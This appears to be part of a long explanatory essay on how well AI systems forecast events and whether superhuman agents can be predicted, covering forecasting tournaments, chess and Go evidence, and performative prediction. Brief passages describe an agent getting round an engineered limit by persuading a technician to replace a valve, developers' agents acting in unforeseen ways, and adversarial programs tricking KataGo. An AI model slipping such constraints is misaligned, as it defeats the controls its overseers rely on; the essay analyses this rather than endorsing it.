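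This is weaker evidence than it seems. When an event happens, a forecast of 100% scores 0, but forecasts of 92% and 88% score only 0.0064 and 0.0144. The Federal Reserve schedules eight decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen outcomes, and most were probably not in much doubt. The test does suggest that an AI system that relies on the market will share the market's mistakes.

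### Live tournaments

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, FutureEval, that avoids the worst of these problems. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did.

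| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots did not gain on the Pros in the first four seasons, but then they nearly caught up. On the 99 questions the two teams shared in spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so there is no real evidence that either team was better. In July, before Metaculus published either of the 2026 results, Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large leads to support its case.

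Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer because the weak ones lowered the average.

The result that attracted the most attention was an AI's first win in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. The AI won on 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reports, with other AIs second and fifth and humans third and fourth. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

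The start-up Mantic took second place, according to Inc. Russia. Early in the contest, its system gave Abelardo de la Espriella, who went on to win Colombia's presidential election, about a 40% chance of winning, while the average entrant gave him about 30%. One such success proves little, but it is an example of an AI system departing from the crowd's forecast.

The cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. Human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, a season has only about fifty questions, and with hundreds of entrants the winner needs luck as well as skill. The scoring rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can check the news at all hours. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring cup. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027 and has no final result yet.

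### Where the forecasts are weaker

Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch looked for the mistakes behind bad forecasts. They gave AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 and archived web pages from that time, so that the agents could not look up the answers. Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the worst forecasts by the best single agent and found serious reasoning errors in 24. The agent often misjudged what political and business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they had announced.

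In one case, the agent had to forecast whether a Nigerian university union would call a national strike of at least a week before the end of the year. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike, and its president had promised that the next phase would be total. The agent treated this promise as a commitment rather than a bargaining position and estimated a 72% chance of a national strike. A better system that the researchers had built estimated 30%, because the two sides were making progress in negotiations and the union usually gave the government some extra time after a warning strike. The union suspended the warning strike and signed an agreement in December.

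All these questions ask whether something will happen, but people who have to make decisions more often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another occurs, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the election. A later post on Astral Codex Ten, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI systems are still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expect gradual improvement, and they are working on a new test.

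Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what effect a choice would have. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad this year. Voters throw out the government 80% of the time in a bad economy and 30% of the time in a good one. Next year's economy has a 70% chance of being bad if this year's is bad and a 20% chance if this year's is good, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts for a bad economy next year are 56% if the opposition wins and 31% if it loses. This gap could be mistaken for harm done by the opposition, though the winner has no effect on the economy in this example. The forecasts differ because a bad economy this year makes both an opposition win and a bad economy next year more likely.

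A causal forecast has to separate the effect of who wins an election from the effect of the economy. One way is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible state of the economy. For example, if the economy is bad now and the chance of a bad year is 70% whoever wins, the apparent harm from one candidate winning disappears. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, although nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

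Researchers can't check causal forecasts of real elections, because each election happens only once. The institute therefore plans to use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing and replay the game to measure the effect directly. The eight worlds of Music Lab used the same idea. A game is much simpler than a country, but the test could show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones.

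Long-range forecasting is harder still to test. The questions in these tournaments are settled within months, but governments often need to look years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge at that range, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to find out. Researchers could test a model on old questions, but only if it knew nothing about what happened next, which is difficult to guarantee. Claude Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026, and when Liptay and colleagues tested it on their questions from October 2025, it appeared to use knowledge of later events.

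### Have events become harder to predict?

Liptay and colleagues also gave two versions of Google's Gemini model the same questions, research summaries and prompt. The newer version had a Brier score of 0.129, better than the older version's 0.138. Because the events and documents were identical, the improvement came from better analysis alone, and anyone who read the newer model's forecasts would have benefited from it. This bears directly on the claim that better analysis makes events less predictable.

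The average squared error of market prices on ForecastBench's questions rose by 37% between April and August 2026, from about 0.056 to 0.077. The set of questions changed over that period as new ones were settled, and Dominus attributes the rise to a harder set. Researchers would have to follow the same kinds of question for years to find out whether the world was becoming less predictable. Nothing in the results so far suggests that it is, though these contests were not designed to detect such a change.

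The record is also compatible with a limit on how far machines can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people's error is already close to the irreducible minimum. So far no machine has clearly beaten the best human teams, but that would also be true if machines had reached parity and were about to overtake them. The FutureEval scores for spring and summer 2026 are too close together to show whether progress has stopped. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within two years.

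Most people would gain a lot from AI systems that only matched human superforecasters. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. The short tournaments have not tested whether AI systems match superforecasters 300 days ahead. If AI systems do, someone who could never have hired a superforecaster can now forecast about five times as far ahead with the same reliability.

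## Predicting an agent more intelligent than the forecaster

The AI systems in these tournaments only produce forecasts. Once a system also acts, by trading, writing software or running experiments, predicting events requires predicting its choices too. Vinge's 1993 essay treated this as the point where human foresight fails. Chess is a good test of that idea because machines have outplayed the best humans for decades.

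### The Deep Blue argument

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and became the first machine to defeat a reigning world chess champion in a match. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, uses Deep Blue to argue for the principle:

1. Suppose a person could always predict Deep Blue's next move without help from a machine.
2. She could then play that move herself in the same position, so she could play at least as well as Deep Blue.
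3. She cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So she cannot always predict its next move.

A chess player weaker than Deep Blue can't reliably predict its every move, because she could then play as well as it does by making the moves she predicted. This doesn't establish how many of its moves she can predict. Suppose she gets nine moves in ten right and her misses fall at random. Her chance of predicting all forty moves in a game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. She could predict Deep Blue's moves very well and still be a much weaker player, since one bad miss can lose a game.

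*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared the moves that people played in real games with the choices of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program. One strong version of Leela chose the same move as the human 40% of the time, and the best version did so 46% of the time. If those players had predicted that Leela would choose the same moves they did, they would have been right just as often. A random guess among thirty legal moves is right about 3% of the time.

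Step 2 assumes that anyone who knows the right move can make it. This is true in chess but not in every activity. A person can predict that a champion sprinter will finish in under ten seconds without being able to run that fast. Step 3 fails in very simple games, which is why Arbital limits the principle to activities too complicated for perfect play. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw with them.

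The words "without help from a machine" are also necessary, because a person with a second Deep Blue could usually predict the move in three minutes. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could also predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than a thousand years to work out a three-minute move. The move is unpredictable only relative to an observer with limited time, as the pseudorandom string is to someone without the seed.

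Outside chess, a copy of the agent helps less because it needs the same inputs as the original. To predict how an AI system will trade shares next month, a forecaster would have to give the copy next month's prices and news. The agent might also learn of the forecast and do the opposite.

### From chess to superintelligence

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the Deep Blue argument into a general proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what specific actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no one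 can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "decisions" means all of the superintelligence's decisions. Someone who correctly predicts that a superintelligence will run a factory's machines when electricity is cheapest has not become as smart as the superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that his result limits how good statistical forecasts can be but does not rule out ones that beat chance. Forecasters need to know where that limit lies, but the proof does not show it.

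Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. The chess data don't fit this well. The version of Leela that matched human moves 40% of the time did so whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, which spans fairly weak to strong amateurs. If the gap mattered as much as he suggests, the stronger players should have agreed with Leela more often. This is only rough evidence, since weaker players' games may contain more positions with an obvious move.

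A more capable system is not automatically good at predicting less capable ones either. Leela, which is far stronger than the people it was tested on, matched their moves 40% of the time. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network trained to predict people's moves in fast online games, which got 57.1% right. The tests used different sets of games, but the gap suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whether the model was built for the purpose.

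Networks that imitate stronger players test the proof more directly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish 16 to evaluate the positions in 10 million human games, then trained networks to predict its evaluations. Stockfish searches through many possible continuations before it moves. Without such search, the largest network still solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, however, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. That gap implies that the network would score less than 9% of the points against Stockfish on average.

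The pattern is similar in Go. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that networks trained only to imitate top experts' games had not risen above the middle expert level on online servers. Accuracy can even improve while playing strength falls. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gave a strong chess network extra training on puzzles alone. It improved more on tactical puzzles than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 rating points.

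These results show that a forecaster can predict a stronger agent fairly well without matching its skill, and no forecaster of human affairs expects to do better than that. The results don't refute Yampolskiy's proof, because the imitators were not perfect predictors.

The LessWrong post *more on predicting agents* explains partial success in terms of what a predictor needs, which is enough observations of the agent and a model rich enough to represent its behaviour. Suppose an agent answers every number with its square, and a forecaster can only draw straight lines. After seeing it answer 10 with 100 and 11 with 121, she predicts 142 for 12, close to the true answer of 144. For 20 she predicts 310, but the true answer is 400. Her model is too simple, but it works well close to the cases she has seen.

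### Less certain about actions, more certain about results

Forecasters often care about how a game ends rather than about each move. As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win, which Arbital calls "Vingean uncertainty".

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would try to guess the best move, so his forecast would be the same for both players. But if they play each other, he expects Kasparov to win, a prediction that could turn out to be false. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but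 he is confident that it will reach the airport.

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) uses a thought experiment to separate forecasting a chess player's moves from forecasting how good those moves will be. In every position, Yudkowsky writes down a probability for each move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but he expects the computer to play much worse. Suppose he gives a total of 2% in each position to moves that lose at once, because he doesn't realise how bad they are. Over forty moves, the computer has a 55% chance of making at least one such move, while Kasparov would almost never make one.

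A commenter on the post replied that an opponent who moves completely at random is just as hard to predict, yet each surprising move by that opponent makes a human player more confident of winning. The commenter is right, so surprise alone is not evidence of intelligence. A forecaster who already knows that Kasparov is strong can take a strange move as a sign that he has found something good, but she needs his record of results to know that he is strong.

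Another reader thought the airport example less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is more predictable than the actions because the thermostat corrects for whatever happens, as a driver does by taking another street when a road is closed. A thermostat isn't intelligent, so this kind of predictability doesn't require intelligence, though intelligence increases the range of obstacles an agent can get around.

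A reasoner with unlimited computing power would never experience Vingean uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, knowing that an agent will act rationally amounts to knowing which actions it will take. Only a limited reasoner can know that the agent will act rationally without knowing what it will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, wrote a technical paper on this problem, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. They were interested in AI systems that design their own successors. Such a system can't work out what a more intelligent successor will do, but it still has to decide whether the successor will serve its goals.

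### What Elo ratings predict

Chess has a formula for predicting results without predicting moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past games, and the expected score depends only on the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The last column of the table gives the best expected Brier score for a forecast of the winner, assuming no draws.

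| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.230 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.183 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

A forecaster who doesn't know the rules of chess can get these scores by looking up the two players' ratings. If one player is rated 800 points higher, she can be almost certain of the result without being able to predict a single move. If the players are rated equally, she can't do better than a coin toss, however well they play.

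The ratings being compared have to come from games against similar opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Anyone who compared a rating from one group with a rating from the other could misjudge a player's lead by nearly 600 points.

A high rating can also hide a specific weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. Winning that often would normally take a rating lead of about 600 points. Human experts learned to use the same trick unaided. A forecaster who compared the players' general skill at Go would have confidently picked the wrong winner.

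### An unknown goal

To predict the result of Kasparov's game, Yudkowsky needs to know that Kasparov wants to win, that only chess moves will decide the game, and that Kasparov is the better player. These conditions are much harder to satisfy outside chess.

A passenger who doesn't know the driver's destination can't work it out from the driver's skill, although a more skilled driver is more likely to reach it. Suppose that an agent is certain to achieve its goal and that a forecaster considers three incompatible goals equally likely. She has to give each outcome a probability of one-third, for an expected Brier score of 0.222 on each. That is close to the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing and always answers 50%, and making the agent more capable would not improve it.

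Developers of AI systems are closer to this position than the programmers of Deep Blue were. They choose the training tasks, but they can't tell from the resulting network exactly what it will pursue in a new situation. In 2026, several developers discovered that their own agents had done things the developers had not foreseen.

Knowing only some of an agent's goals still helps a forecaster. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestion, from a comment on Vinge's essay, that forecasters could list the values that the builders of the first superintelligence are likely to have, and work out what world each set of values would lead to. Some intermediate steps are also useful for many goals. Almost any large project needs energy and materials, so a forecaster could expect an ambitious agent to acquire them even if she didn't know what they were for. This would help her predict electricity demand much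 more than election results.

### An open setting

Deep Blue could choose only among legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent uncontainable when people can't imagine all the options available to it. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice, but only on the board, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces. An agent with access to the internet, money and people has far more options than a chess program.

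Strong cognitive uncontainability means that people would not recognise an agent's winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house and is shown a sketch of an air conditioner. That person would understand why running river water over the walls might work, but not why the air conditioner would, because it relies on facts about gases that nobody knew at the time.

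Even so, if she trusted the engineer, the homeowner could predict that the house would get cooler, but not the noise, the hot air outside or the demand for electricity. Side effects don't matter in chess because only the result counts. But in social forecasting, the side effects of an agent's plan may be the events that people want to predict, so knowing that the agent will succeed may not help much.

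Constraints make even an open setting partly predictable. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. In his comment on Vinge, Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures in the same way. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata in which no shortcut exists for computing every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these automata.

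Engineers can add constraints of their own. If they connect a program to a valve that opens no more than halfway, they know it will never open the valve fully, even if they can't predict which settings it will choose. Yampolskiy's proof concerns specific actions, not whether those actions stay within safe limits, so it doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. However, as Arbital points out, every computer is part of the physical world. An agent that can persuade a technician to replace the valve is not bound by the limit.

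### Rivals and the limits of skill

When several superhuman agents interact, people may be unable to predict either their actions or the result. Stockfish is generally considered the strongest chess program, but Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela with their new network beat it in several tournaments, including the final of a 32-program knockout cup. Everyone knew the rules and both programs' goals, and that either program would have easily beaten any human, but it was still hard to predict which would win. The new network raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, a large gain for a top program, but this gives an expected score of only 0.64 against the version it replaced.

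In business or politics, rivals may also cooperate, change sides or deliberately randomise their choices. Bostrom thought that competing superintelligences would be predictable in some ways because each would respond sensibly to incentives. This might help someone forecast the price of a product that many of them sell, but not which seller will survive.

Skill also matters less when the outcome depends mostly on chance, as in pinball, where nobody can predict more than a few bounces. AI Impacts points out that a superhuman player could still react faster than a person and choose shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. A forecaster could therefore expect it to score higher on average, but she could not predict a single game as confidently as a chess match between players 800 rating points apart.

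### Relying on experts

People already make plans that depend on experts whose actions they can't predict. Patients don't know what a surgeon will do at each step of an operation, and Yudkowsky books his flight without knowing which route his friend will take to the airport. These examples are a good objection to the idea that people can't plan once more intelligent agents are making decisions. Such agents could even make some results easier to predict, just as a good driver's arrival time is easier to predict than a bad driver's.

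But Yudkowsky's confidence depends on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, knowing enough about the city and planning well enough to get him there. Patients can judge a surgeon's skill by how often the surgeon's past operations succeeded, but a superhuman agent would have no comparable record on a task that nobody had attempted, and its record on easier tasks might be a poor guide. Monroe and colleagues could measure the difference in strength between two versions of Leela by playing 2,000 games between them, but a government that asked a superhuman agent to redesign its pension system would get only one trial and might wait decades for the result.

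## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative forecast is one that changes the outcome it describes because people or machines act on it. Published forecasts of human behaviour can do this, unlike forecasts of the tides. For example, if a government published an AI's forecast of the effects of its new pension system, people would consider that forecast when deciding when to retire, and their decisions could change those effects.

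### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. A forecast can also be self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. Fewer people then fall ill, and the forecast looks wrong in hindsight, though it may have been right about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

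The best-known case from finance is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who found in 2003 that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. MacKenzie later distinguished three cases: people merely use a model, using it changes what they do, or those changes make the world more like the model.

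Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on whether people want to do what others are doing. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who imitate what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers who avoid a road because they hear it will be jammed are acting as hermits, and the jam shrinks. If depositors rush to withdraw their money because they hear that others will, they are acting as trackers, and the bank fails.

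People are more likely to change their plans in response to a forecast if the forecaster has a good record. A forecaster with an excellent record can move a whole market or electorate, especially if everyone consults the same one. AI systems that forecast well and cost a few dollars per question could therefore influence markets and electorates far more than human superforecasters have.

### An announcement that comes true

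In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. Two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance.

Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single quantity between 0 and 1, such as a share of the vote, the proof uses the gap R(P) − P. The gap can't be negative when P is 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and it can't be positive when P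 is 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

In an election, for example, a candidate might win 52% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so a published forecast changes the result:

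result = 0.52 + 0.3 × (forecast − 0.5)

Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if no forecast were published, and each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the result. A pollster who publishes 52% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 52.6%. If she publishes 52.6% instead, the result will be 52.78%. To find the forecast that comes true, she solves forecast = 0.52 + 0.3 × (forecast − 0.5), which gives about 52.9%. If voters preferred the underdog, so that each point subtracted 0.3 points instead, the forecast that comes true would be about 51.5%. Because votes are whole numbers, she might still miss by about one vote.

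The figure of 0.3 is invented. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strongly polls push voters towards the leader or the underdog. Whatever its true size, the effect should grow with trust in the forecaster. If we replace the 0.3 in the formula with s, the forecast that comes true puts the candidate 2/(1 − s) points above 50%. That is 2.9 points when s is 0.3 and 20 points when s is 0.9. In the second case, the candidate wins 70% of the vote after an accurate forecast and 52% with no forecast.

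A person who has studied only elections without such forecasts would expect 52% and miss by 18 points, while anyone who reads the published forecast knows the result. In this case, publishing a trusted machine's analysis makes the event less predictable to people without the machine's help. People with access to the machine can predict the event perfectly, though largely because the forecast caused it.

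Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. If a trusted forecaster announces that a shaky bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails, but if she announces that it will survive, they leave their money in and it does. She is choosing the outcome, and since either forecast would be accurate, accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one. Palacio-Vera shows that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even if no correct private one was possible.

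Finding the right announcement is harder than proving it exists, because the forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe her. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the main difficulty in social forecasting was getting the private forecast right, but Palacio-Vera objects that a forecaster might never learn enough about R to find the right public one. He cites Rothschild's 1964 study of a farm market in which prices never reached equilibrium if the public forecast was even slightly off. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and if enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her.

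Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This is awkward for a superhuman analyst, whose main strength is the breadth of its data, but the result shows only that such failures are possible, not how common they are.

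### When no announcement is right

Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out is 50% or more. One pupil will certainly drop out without help and certainly stay with it. If the forecaster announces a risk below 50%, the pupil gets no help and drops out, so the true risk is 100%. If she announces 50% or more, the pupil gets help and stays, so the true risk is 0%. Every forecast she could announce is therefore wrong, whether it is a probability or a plain "yes" or "no". The 1954 result doesn't apply because the true risk jumps when the forecast reaches 50%.

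Perdomo and colleagues describe the same situation abstractly. A forecaster who keeps replacing her forecast with the latest outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The best Brier score she can get is 0.25, by announcing 50%, although someone who could see her forecast and knew the school's rule would predict every outcome correctly.

Such jumps are common, because organisations often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of school counsellors and proves that calibrated forecasts exist even when outcomes jump, if the forecaster can choose her announcements partly at random. Given many pupils like this one, she could toss a coin for each and announce either 50% or 49.9%. The pupils given 50% all stay and those given 49.9% all leave, so about half leave overall, as the forecasts imply.

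This is a weak sort of calibration, because it holds only if 49.9% and 50% are treated as the same forecast. When they are checked separately, both were as misleading as they could be.

More usefully, the proof shows that the forecaster doesn't need to know R. She can learn by making forecasts and watching what follows. The guaranteed limit on her error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases cuts it to about a tenth. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection for a school system with thousands of pupils, but it helps little with presidential elections, which are rare and may not provoke the same reaction twice.

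### Predicting someone who wants to be unpredictable

A person can deliberately make a forecast of her own behavior wrong. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she takes. She has all the predictor's information about her, and the time and means to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will take the train, she takes the bus. So the information either doesn't imply which option she will take or implies the wrong one.

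Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can reconstruct it without hearing it. Scriven accepts that secret predictions can be correct, but argues that in this case no correct prediction exists.

The predictor can't succeed by reversing his answer to "bus". Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that however many times he reverses himself, the chooser reconstructs his final answer and defies it. A third person who watches them both might do better, but only if the chooser isn't trying to defy this person too, or doesn't know what this person knows. According to Scriven, someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once.

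Lewis and Richardson accept this reasoning but find that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough computing power to finish their calculations about each other. They see no reason to believe this. To predict the chooser, the predictor must work out what her calculations will lead her to do, and those calculations include reconstructing his. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. If only the predictor finishes, his prediction comes true because the chooser can't find out what to avoid. If he can't finish, he has to guess.

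They also consider a chooser who can postpone her decision until she has done all the calculation she needs. If the predictor can also calculate without limit, either both would finish or neither would. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Scriven's argument then supports only the claim that for any given predictor there could be a chooser whom he can't predict, not that some chooser could defeat every predictor.

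An unaided person couldn't reconstruct a superhuman system's calculations, so Scriven's argument gives her little protection against being predicted. She would be safer if she could ask a copy of the system what she was about to do. She could also toss a coin, which Scriven recommends when the chooser can't reconstruct the prediction. If the system can't predict the coin, it has only a one-in-two chance of guessing which of two options she will take.

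*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a related limit that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Suppose machine A must predict whether machine B will answer yes, and B must predict whether A will answer no, each with a yes or a no. A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one machine must be wrong, whatever the laws of physics and however powerful the machines are. The proof requires only that people can set up each machine's question independently of the other's.

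Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, the mathematician Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. The result still allows one machine to predict the other correctly every time, and it allows both to be right about nearly everything else. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper, also proves that at most one of two devices can strongly infer the other, which roughly means being able to work out the other's answer to any question someone might put to it.

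### What secrecy solves

A forecaster who tells nobody and does nothing with her forecast is in much the same position as someone watching the tides, so secrecy removes some of these limits:

| Source of the problem | Does it disappear if the forecast stays private? |
|---|---|
| Readers react to the forecast | Yes |
| An organisation acts when the forecast crosses a threshold | Yes, if the organisation doesn't see it either |
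| A contrary person works out the forecast for herself | No, if she can finish in time |
| Two machines try to predict each other | No |
| The outcome depends on chance or missing data | No |

But a forecast isn't much use unless someone acts on it, and the action can reveal the forecast. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent never says he expects another accident, but the driver understands and may drive more carefully.

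Governments similarly reveal what they expect through their policies. In 1976, Robert Lucas warned that people change their behaviour when policy changes, a point now known as the Lucas critique. For example, suppose unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was high. A government that raised inflation to create jobs might not succeed, because workers would expect higher prices and demand higher wages, leaving employers no reason to hire more people. Keeping the forecast secret would not help, since everyone would notice the inflation.

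Whenever someone uses a model to decide what to do, Lucas's point is a reason to doubt that the patterns in its data will continue to hold. A system that understood why people behaved as they did under the old policy might still predict how they would react to the new one.

### Retraining and performative prediction

Engineers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining, which means fitting the model again to recent data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process settles down. In their notation, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people react to that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z, such as its squared miss. The performative risk is the average loss after people have reacted:

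PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary statistics the distribution is fixed. Here a change to θ alters both the forecasts and the events they describe. This leads to two definitions of a good model:

stable: θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*)

optimal: θ* minimises PR(θ) over all θ

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining gives the same model. An optimal model has the smallest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. In the election example, the forecast of 52.9% is both stable and optimal, because its error is zero.

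Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions on the loss or the data fails, retraining may never settle.

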